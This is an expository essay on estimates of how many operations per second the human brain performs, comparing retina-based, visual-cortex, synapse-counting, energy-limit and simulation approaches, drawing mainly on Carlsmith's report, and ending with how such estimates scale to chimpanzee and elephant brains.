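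*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998) contains several readers' objections to the 1998 estimate and Moravec's replies, all published in the journal where the estimate appeared. Anders Sandberg objected that the volumes of the retina and the brain are not comparable because the two tissues differ in structure and in the constraints on them. He preferred to count neurons, and put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This seems to be a slip, because his ratio gives 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second, which would make Moravec's figure too large by one or two orders of magnitude.

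In his reply to Sandberg, Moravec defended the use of volume by arguing that evolution could produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, since they would need the same materials and energy. He therefore expected brains to maximize computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron.

This is a reasonable argument against counting neurons, but it supports scaling by energy use at least as well as scaling by volume. According to figures Carlsmith collected, the brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, so scaling by energy use would give only 4 × 10¹² operations per second.

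Estimates of the retina's size also differ. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Carlsmith also cites an estimate by Sarpeshkar, who gives an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. With that volume, the brain is about 4,000 times as large as the retina, not 100,000 times, and Moravec's rule gives about 4 × 10¹² operations per second for the brain.

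The table shows the scaling factors that Carlsmith lists and what each does to Moravec's figure of 10⁹ operations per second for the retina.

| Scaling rule | Brain relative to retina | Whole-brain estimate (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

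The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest, although they all start from the same retina and the same program. Choosing between them would require knowing which of these quantities is proportional to the computing a tissue does, and nobody knows that.

### What else the retina does

The method works only if the program does everything that the tissue does. If it does less, the estimate comes out too low.

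Paul Hughes, another reader, thought Moravec had overlooked part of what happens inside neurons. He said that if microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, turned out to play a vital role in the brain's computing, the estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had based his comparison on the output of the whole retina rather than on neurons, so it already included whatever mechanisms produce that output, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

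The main advantage of the functional method is that nobody has to know how a neuron works to use it. But the exception Moravec allowed for turned out to matter, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith lists several other functions. The retina can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal when an expected flash does not appear. It also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and helps suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Each of these would add to the 100 instructions per detection, though the list does not show by how much.

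More recent attempts use neural networks, AI models built from layers of simple units, to predict the signals that ganglion cells send. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained one on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, not far below the 0.8 that Carlsmith gives for the reliability of the retina itself. The network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one second of activity. Most of that computation is the same however many cells the network covers, so the amount per cell falls as the number of cells rises. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 10¹³ FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. Assuming ten cells, a typical number for an experiment, would raise the estimate for the whole retina to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

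A second network, by Batty and colleagues (2017), predicts the responses of primate cells and needs about 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹⁴ for a retina. Moravec's figure is only 1,000 instructions per second per cell. Scaling up the two networks' requirements by the factors in the table gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The retina networks probably use far more computation than the retina's job requires, so estimates based on them are probably too high and do not show that Moravec was wrong by a factor of 10,000 or more. The networks have a harder job than his program, since they predict when individual cells fire, and the rest of the brain may not need that much detail. Their designers also did not try to find the smallest network that would work. Carlsmith compares the salamander network with EfficientNet-B2, a program that names the objects in photographs and detects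 edges as a step towards recognising them. EfficientNet-B2 needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s when run ten times a second, even though it takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and the salamander network takes black-and-white images of 50 by 50.

Other shortcomings lower those estimates. Both networks learned from a narrow range of images, and neither adapts to changes in lighting. Carlsmith treats the results as weak evidence for a higher brain estimate.

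A working artificial retina would be a better test than a prediction. E.J. Chichilnisky's laboratory at Stanford was developing one when Carlsmith interviewed him for Open Philanthropy (*A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*). Markus Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, told Carlsmith that such devices were held back by the difficulty of connecting them to the right fibres of the optic nerve, not by a lack of computing power.

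### Whether the rest of the brain resembles the retina

Scaling up assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain, or a billion of its neurons, does as much computing as the same amount of retina. The estimate is too low if the rest of the brain does more, and too high if it does less.

Sandberg suspected it does more. The retina has to be flat, which puts its cells further apart, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. He also worried that the retina might be a misleading sample because it is so specialised. Carlsmith adds that the retina probably changes less through learning than the brain does, and that its cells have fewer connections and fewer feedback loops.

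Moravec admitted that the retina is not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He thought his estimate could be too high, because vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average tissue. But it could also be too low, because evolution had more freedom in the rest of the brain, which does not need to be transparent, and may have found better designs there.

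Meister also saw nothing especially simple about the retina, which he thought probably had about a hundred cell types and used almost every known chemical messenger. The brain's greater connectivity and learning seem to deserve more weight than transparency, because they directly affect how much a program would have to compute, but nobody has quantified them.

Sandberg offered a calculation that doesn't rely on the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ groups of neurons, assumed that each has links to 1% of the others, and allowed 100 signals a second on each of the resulting 10¹⁴ links. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec objected to counting signals, because the same number of them can produce very different amounts of useful computation depending on how the parts are arranged. His own first estimate, from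 the early 1970s, had used a similar method. It compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and came to 10¹² per second.

### Comparing the visual cortex with image-recognition networks

Part of the cortex is a more representative sample of the brain than the retina is. The visual cortex processes what the eyes send, starting in area V1, and image-recognition networks seem to do some of the same work. Units in their early layers respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in V1 do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used such a network to predict how neurons in monkey V1 respond to natural images. It accounted for 51.6% of the variation that a model could in principle explain, slightly more than a network they trained directly on the neurons' responses.

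Carlsmith based his estimate on EfficientNet-B2. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and its top five guesses include the right one about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the model would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match them.

V1 contains between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons. If V1 did only what EfficientNet-B2 does, scaling up by neuron count would give at most about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith made two upward corrections to this figure, because he assumed that the visual cortex uses only a small share of its capacity to name objects and that a network as good as a person in every respect would have to be larger.

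In his middle case, the network needs 100 times as much computation to be fully human-level, or 10¹² FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and uses 1% of its capacity for the task, so the task takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by those shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

| Case | Capacity used for the task | Share of the whole brain | Increase needed for human level | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
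|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The largest result is 30,000 times the smallest. Almost all of that difference comes from the assumed numbers in the middle columns, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

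The share of capacity is hard to estimate because V1 has more than one function. In mice, its activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it believes it is in a maze. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 monkey neurons, and the image on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in only about half of them. In that half, it explained 28% on average. If the network explains half of this, it accounts for about 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7% of the variation in V1. Carlsmith's high case uses 1%, which looks conservative by comparison. But explaining variation in a neuron's activity is not the same as performing its function, and Carlsmith doubts that the share has a definite value, comparing the question to "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

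The increase needed for human level is no easier to estimate. The factor of 10 allows for the eye's finer detail, since the optic nerve has a million fibres and the network has about 150,000 input values. The factor of 100 is roughly the increase in computation for a larger network that handles unfamiliar photographs better. Carlsmith added another factor of 10 for further improvements, but no measurement supported it. Even the larger network had weaknesses in 2020. Tiny changes to a picture could make image-recognition networks mistake one object for another, and people can probably name many more than 1,000 kinds of object.

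Locating every object in a picture takes more computation than naming the picture's main subject. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates objects, used 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Basing the estimates on EfficientDet-D7 would raise all the results in the table unless one also assumed that locating objects occupies more of the brain.

Inefficient programs cause the opposite error. A program that does the task shows how much computation is enough, but a better program might need less. The chip maker Cerebras, which Carlsmith cites, claims that between 50% and 98% of the multiplications in neural networks are wasted on ordinary hardware. Removing them would cut the number of multiplications to between a half and a fiftieth of the original.

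The visual cortex comparison relies on too many guesses to give a precise estimate for the whole brain. Carlsmith uses it as a rough check on the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that he prefers on other grounds, and takes it as weak evidence that this range is not far too low. That seems fair, because only the high case of his three, which assumes a factor of 1,000 and 1% of V1, gives a result above 10¹⁷.

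The estimate depends heavily on the choice of network. A forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, compares V1 with a much larger network called CoAtNet-7, which uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image. At ten images a second, and scaled from V1's 280 million neurons to the brain's 86 billion, that gives 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 2,600 times less, although both networks recognise images. Neither result includes Carlsmith's corrections.

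The post's author first assumed that the network did everything V1 does, but dropped that assumption after collecting most of the figures. The eye has 120 million rods, one type of light-sensitive cell, while the network takes in about 250,000 pixels. The visual system also combines blurred glimpses into a steady picture and follows movement, which a network for still images does not do. These omissions make the estimate too low, though the network's size may make it too high.

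Other writers have applied the method to hearing and language, and Carlsmith lists their results without endorsing them. Drexler (2019) estimated that speech recognition takes 10⁹ FLOP/s on a computer and uses more than 0.1% of the brain, which gives at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. For translation, he used 10¹¹ FLOP/s and 1% of the brain, which gives 10¹³. Kurzweil (2005) estimated that a program that locates the sources of sounds needs 10¹¹ calculations per second and that the same task uses 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because a share of 1% would have given 10¹³.

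## Rating the brain by its neurons, synapses and energy

The brain's computing power can also be estimated by counting the signals that pass between neurons and allowing a number of operations for each one. Unlike estimates based on vision, this method does not require guessing how much of the brain a task uses. Carlsmith calls it the mechanistic method and gives it more weight than any other. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signals would therefore do what the brain does, even if it left out most of what happens inside the cells.

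### Counting signals at synapses

A neuron receives signals through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends signals along a single long fibre, the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to the synapses at its end. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience.

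The simplest estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second and by the number of operations a computer needs for each spike.

The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The average firing rate is harder to establish. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10. Carlsmith relies most on calculations of energy use. Lennie (2003) calculated how much energy a spike uses and found that the cortex has enough for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even when he chose values that all underestimated the energy per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. Recordings may also overstate the average, because the usual methods tend to pick out active cells.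 By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

One operation per spike may be enough. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program only has to add the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage. The addition doesn't need high precision. Bartol and colleagues (2015) found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

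His upper figure of 100 operations allows for complications. Sarpeshkar (2010), for example, allows 40 operations for how a spike's effect develops over about 20 milliseconds. Whether a spike releases a packet of chemicals is also partly random, with a probability below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. Carlsmith doubts that this adds many operations, because drawing random numbers takes a program little computation.

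| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving per second, whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Two of the four orders of magnitude between these results come from facts about the brain that neuroscientists haven't established, and the other two come from uncertainty about how much detail the program needs.

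Other writers have made the same calculation since at least 1989, and their results differ mainly because of their inputs. Merkle (1989) assumed 10¹⁵ synapses with ten spikes a second each, which gives 10¹⁶. Tegmark (2017) assumed the same number of synapses and one spike a second, which gives 10¹⁵. Bostrom assumed 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, though he reported it as 10¹⁷. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's calculation would give between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵. These estimates don't confirm one another, because they all assume a few operations per spike and would all be wrong if that assumption were wrong.

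The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no operations until a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. At one operation per synapse every millisecond, the brain would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, raising the low estimate ten-thousandfold. Carlsmith thinks the extra operations reflect how people build computers rather than what the brain's tasks require, and some newer chips are designed to skip multiplications by zero.

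On any figure in Carlsmith's wide range, the fastest supercomputer had less computing power than the human brain in 1997 and has more in 2026. ASCI Red, the fastest when Deep Blue won, had a brain-equivalent of between 0.00001 and 0.1. LineShine, the fastest today, has one of between 22 and 220,000.

### When a neuron fires

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires, which may take about as much computation as handling the synapses. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron 1,000 times a second, while a synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds.

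The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how closely the program imitates it. The units in AI models only add up their inputs and apply a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations for the flow of ions (charged atoms) through the cell's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich devised a model with only two equations that he says can reproduce all the same firing patterns. More detailed models divide the dendrites into many compartments, each with its own voltage.

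| Model of a neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in an AI model | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Detailed model with many compartments | Perhaps 10¹⁰ every millisecond | Perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith bases his upper figure on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which he considers more detailed than necessary, mainly because simpler models have predicted the firing of real neurons fairly well. In one test he lists, researchers injected a random current into neurons in a dish. A simple model predicted 60% of the spikes in one type of cortical neuron and 82% in another.

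Tests like this are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers often inject the current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions need to be, because the function of a given neuron is unknown in most of the brain. Carlsmith points out that a model could predict the volume and rhythm of a conversation quite well without producing one meaningful sentence.

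### Dendrites and the seven-layer network

Signals that arrive on the same dendrite can interact instead of simply adding up, and dendrites can produce their own spikes. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from dendrites in living animals and found that they spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. If dendrites do a lot of computing, models that leave them out underestimate how much computation the brain does.

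Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites uses 1,000 operations to add up the inputs and ten more to apply a function to the sum. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, takes 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 operations, plus 20 to combine the results in the cell body. The number of operations rises from 1,010 to 1,120, or by 11%. Dendrites form a branching tree, so a neuron can't have more such branches than inputs, and even in the extreme case the number of operations rises only about elevenfold.

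This works only for a program that adds up all 1,000 inputs at every time step. Carlsmith counts only the spikes that arrive. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike a second, that is an average of one operation per millisecond. A hundred branches that each need at least one operation every millisecond would raise the neuron's total about a hundredfold. He acknowledges this, and considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing requires.

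The best-known evidence that imitating a neuron takes a lot of computation comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained a neural network to imitate a single neuron of the cortex. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. The network predicted the neuron's spikes to the millisecond and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in its voltage. Each simulated millisecond takes about 10 million multiplications and as many additions, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

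Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse whose effect depends on the voltage and lasts unusually long. When the researchers removed them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The neuron in this experiment was a detailed computer model given random inputs, so the result shows how hard it is to copy that model. A real neuron could be simpler or more complicated. The researchers also describe their network as an upper bound, since a much smaller one might work as well. Copying everything a neuron does may also take far more computing than the neuron contributes to the brain's work. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does.

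Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to teach a living neuron a task their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single neuron could learn it, the case for a very high estimate of the brain's computing power would be strong. Paul Christiano, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do this.

Tim Dettmers (2015) also made a very high estimate, 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, by including computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. By his figures, this was almost two million times the practical speed of the fastest computer of 2013. LineShine would have a brain-equivalent of only 0.002 on this estimate. But the estimate covers what dendrites could compute, which may be far more than the brain needs. Kurzweil (2005) made a smaller allowance for dendrites, 1,000 calculations for each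 spike arriving at a synapse. He assumed 10¹⁶ such events a second, for an upper limit of 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

### Learning and slower signals

The estimate so far has used fixed synaptic weights, but a brain also learns. Some of the changes involved in learning are too rare to matter for the total. An adult human brain grows a few hundred new neurons a day at most. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of the small bumps on dendrites disappeared and formed again over two weeks. Even if a program needed a huge number of operations for each of these events, they would add little to the operations needed to handle 10¹³ or more spikes a second.

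Changes in synaptic weight are much more frequent. A common rule in neuroscience strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, and takes perhaps three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training AI models, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse keeps several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by two to thirty. Carlsmith therefore allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning as well.

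This allowance is one of the weakest parts of his estimate, as he says, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain also adjusts its ion channels, the openings through which ions enter and leave a cell. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so if Kording is right, the allowance would have to be much larger.

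The brain also has slower ways of sending signals. Neuropeptides are large molecules that drift between cells and affect whole groups of them, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, respond to neurons and can influence them, but many of their signals take seconds. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one people used to believe.

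Carlsmith accepts that some of these signals matter for what the brain does, but doubts that they add much to the total, because they are slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than spikes. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but it could fail if very many slow processes ran at the same time, or if a program had to update the slow variables as often as the fast ones because they affect each other. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, stressed that slow and fast processes do interact. At the other extreme, Thagard (2002) got 10²¹ calculations a second by treating the brain's proteins, instead of its neurons, as the processors.

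### The energy limit

The brain's energy use puts an upper limit on the estimate, however neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is 0.693. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvins, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

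The true maximum is somewhat lower, because at least a quarter of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins. This makes little difference to a limit meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it turns two numbers into one. An 8-bit operation starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so a computer running on the brain's power and at its temperature could do at most 9 × 10²⁰ such operations a second. Current designs for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits along the way, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

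But the limit applies to how many bits the brain erases, not to how many FLOP/s a computer needs to do the same work. These can differ because some hard calculations don't have to erase any bits. For example, no two pairs of primes have the same product, so finding the primes from their product loses no information, yet it can take a lot of arithmetic. Factoring one such product of about 800 bits took roughly 900 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

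Turning the limit into a cap on FLOP/s also requires assuming that each useful step in the brain uses at least as much energy as erasing one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to replace that step. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that the brain needs far fewer FLOP/s than the limit allows. Their best argument is that the brain's parts use much more energy than the physical minimum. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase a bit. Each molecule of ATP, which fuels cells, releases about 36 times that minimum, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to achieve as much as one FLOP does. If so, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be enough.

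Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, disagreed with the majority. He thought some of the brain's processes might both waste almost no energy and contribute to its computing.

The estimates by Dettmers and from the seven-layer network are both below 7 × 10²¹, so Landauer's principle alone does not rule them out. Christiano's argument would rule them out, because they are 50 and 100 times his figure. His argument relies on a judgement about how much a cell can do with one molecule of fuel. That judgement is less certain than the physics but still seems more reliable than the guesses about dendrites.

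### Communication and memory

FLOP/s leaves out memory and the connections between components, and Carlsmith simply assumes that a computer would have enough of both.

If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, the brain's synapses hold between 60 and 600 terabytes. Other estimates are as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse. Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes to store the weights in a brain simulation, more memory than he had, so his program had to recalculate the simulated brain's wiring at every time step. A machine can therefore have a brain-equivalent above 1 and still be unable to run a brain-sized model at a useful speed.

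The brain's computing power in FLOP/s can also be estimated indirectly, from how much information it moves. Christiano estimated that a spike carries about ten bits, mostly through its timing. On that basis, he put the brain's long-distance traffic at about 10⁹ bytes a second and its traffic between nearby neurons at about 10¹¹. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its own memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to and from other chips. The chip therefore moves about 10 times as much data as the brain over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If evolution and chip designers are each about as good at computation as at communication, the brain should perform fewer than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

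The research group AI Impacts used a different measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a computer can follow the links in a large random network. Supercomputers already have TEPS scores. AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed, which gives the brain between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The few computers it compared reached about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain's equivalent would be between about 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

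One approach puts the brain below 10¹⁴ and the other above 10¹⁶. Both assume that the brain has the same ratio of computing to communication as some machine, but this ratio varies a lot between machines. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate in detail. Communication may be more useful as a separate requirement than as a substitute for counting operations.

### Why simulating a brain costs more than doing its work

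Researchers who simulate brains give higher figures than those who estimate only the computing power needed to do a brain's work. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Their program updated each neuron at every time step, for example once a millisecond, but each synapse only when a spike arrived. IBM's Dharmendra Modha, a member of the team, was quoted the same year as saying that a computer comparable to the brain would need 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, less than a twentieth as much.

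The cost rises steeply with the level of detail. Henry Markram, who led an effort to simulate the brain in detail, put a very detailed simulation at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2018 he estimated that a simulation of the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10²⁹. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the cost at many levels:

| What the simulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
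| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between the second and third rows. Carlsmith notes that the attendees are unlikely to be typical of neuroscientists.

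A simulation has to compute everything that happens in the tissue at the chosen level of detail, whether or not it affects the outcome. A neuron that helps locusts jump clear of approaching objects seems to calculate a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition through the flow of ions in its dendrites and cell body. Simulating that flow means solving equations for many points along the cell thousands of times a second. A program that only had to trigger the jump could do the three calculations directly.

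A program may not need to copy a neural circuit exactly, even where individual neurons matter. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that drive the stomach's muscles. Simulations of this circuit with very different synaptic strengths produce almost the same rhythm, so a program doesn't need the exact strengths found in any one crab.

An 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors on a digital chip. Counting each transistor as one operation would rate a single multiplication at 3,000 operations. Counting synapses may overrate the brain's computing power in the same way, if many of them work together on something that a program could do in one step.

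Markram's figure for a molecular simulation of the brain is almost 60 million times the number of bits the brain can erase in a second with the energy it uses. If the arguments that link erased bits to FLOP/s are sound, such a simulation would need at least that many times the computing power required to do the brain's job.

Having enough computing power doesn't guarantee a working simulation. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Hodgkin–Huxley models of all 302 would need less than 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of what Deep Blue's ordinary processors reached on Linpack in 1997. Yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations.

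### Carlsmith's conclusion and what it means

These results explain Carlsmith's overall conclusion that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. The lower figure is in the middle of the range he gets by counting signals. The higher figure is just below the energy limit and close to the estimates by Dettmers and from the seven-layer network.

Signals at synapses, firing and learning each come to roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but this agreement supports the range less than it seems to, because he didn't work out the three estimates independently. He started from one operation per spike and checked whether a hundred times as much would cover the other models he had found. He also warns that the experts he interviewed may lean towards low figures because of how he chose them.

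Even so, he thinks the true requirement is more likely to be below this range than above it. He gives several reasons in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a shorter summary of his findings. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program may not have to model each one. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells and could never redesign it from scratch, so engineers may find ways to do the same things with less computation. These are good reasons to expect that less would be enough in principle, but they don't guarantee that anyone will find the more efficient program.

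Newer estimates haven't narrowed the range. Sharma's central figure from 2026 is ten times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and the results of the 2025 paper that modelled the brain as a computing architecture are up to about 6,000 times as high, though still well below 10²¹.

Part of the disagreement comes from the idea that some number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Someone can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river, but no particular number of bricks equals the steel. He distinguishes four things that people might mean:

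- **The least computing that would do the brain's tasks by any method.** Studying the brain can't reveal this minimum, because a better method might exist that no brain uses.
- **The computing needed to do the tasks in a brainlike way.** The answer depends on how close the likeness has to be, and Sandberg and Bostrom's table shows how much difference that makes.
- **The computing needed by a program that people could actually find.** This depends on how they search for it, for instance by training AI models, and on how much they can spend.
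- **The brain's own speed, as if it were a manufactured computer.** This either turns into one of the first two meanings or raises new problems, such as what counts as an operation in a neuron.

Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ isn't an exact answer to any of these. A machine rated at 1 brain-equivalent on his figure is probably fast enough to do a brain's work, but one rated at 0.1 might also be fast enough.

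## Placing a chimpanzee and a child on the scale

The brain estimates so far are for an adult human. To estimate the figure for another brain, people multiply the human figure by the ratio of the two brains' sizes, using a measure such as volume or number of neurons. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a human brain and a chimpanzee has a third as many neurons, about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough for the chimpanzee's. This assumes that the computing a brain needs is proportional to the quantity measured. Moravec assumed the same when he scaled up from the retina, but the assumption is safer here because a chimpanzee's brain is much more like a human brain than a retina is.

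### Volume, neurons, cortical neurons or synapses

Brain volume is the easiest quantity to measure, and weight works equally well because brain tissue has about the same density in all mammals. Both are reasonably good for comparing primates with each other, but not for comparing them with other mammals, whose brains pack neurons less tightly. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared results from her laboratory, which turned brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counted the cells in it. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves are bigger. Among primates, it is only 11 times as large. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons, while a human brain of that weight has 86 billion.

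Hoofed animals also have large brains for their number of neurons. The cortex of a springbok, a small antelope, weighs 62.8 grams and has 375 million neurons, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. An owl monkey's cortex weighs 10.6 grams but has 442 million neurons.

Counting neurons avoids this problem but gives heavy weight to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Of the 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 69 billion are in the cerebellum, and most of these are tiny cells with few connections. The African elephant is an extreme case. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, with 97.5% in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion in the cortex. An elephant therefore rates as three humans by total neurons, but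 as about a third of a human, and below a chimpanzee, by cortical neurons.

Cortical neurons may be the better guide to ability. Herculano-Houzel cites Roth and Dicke (2005), who compared species and concluded that intelligence correlates best with the number of cortical neurons and how fast they conduct signals.

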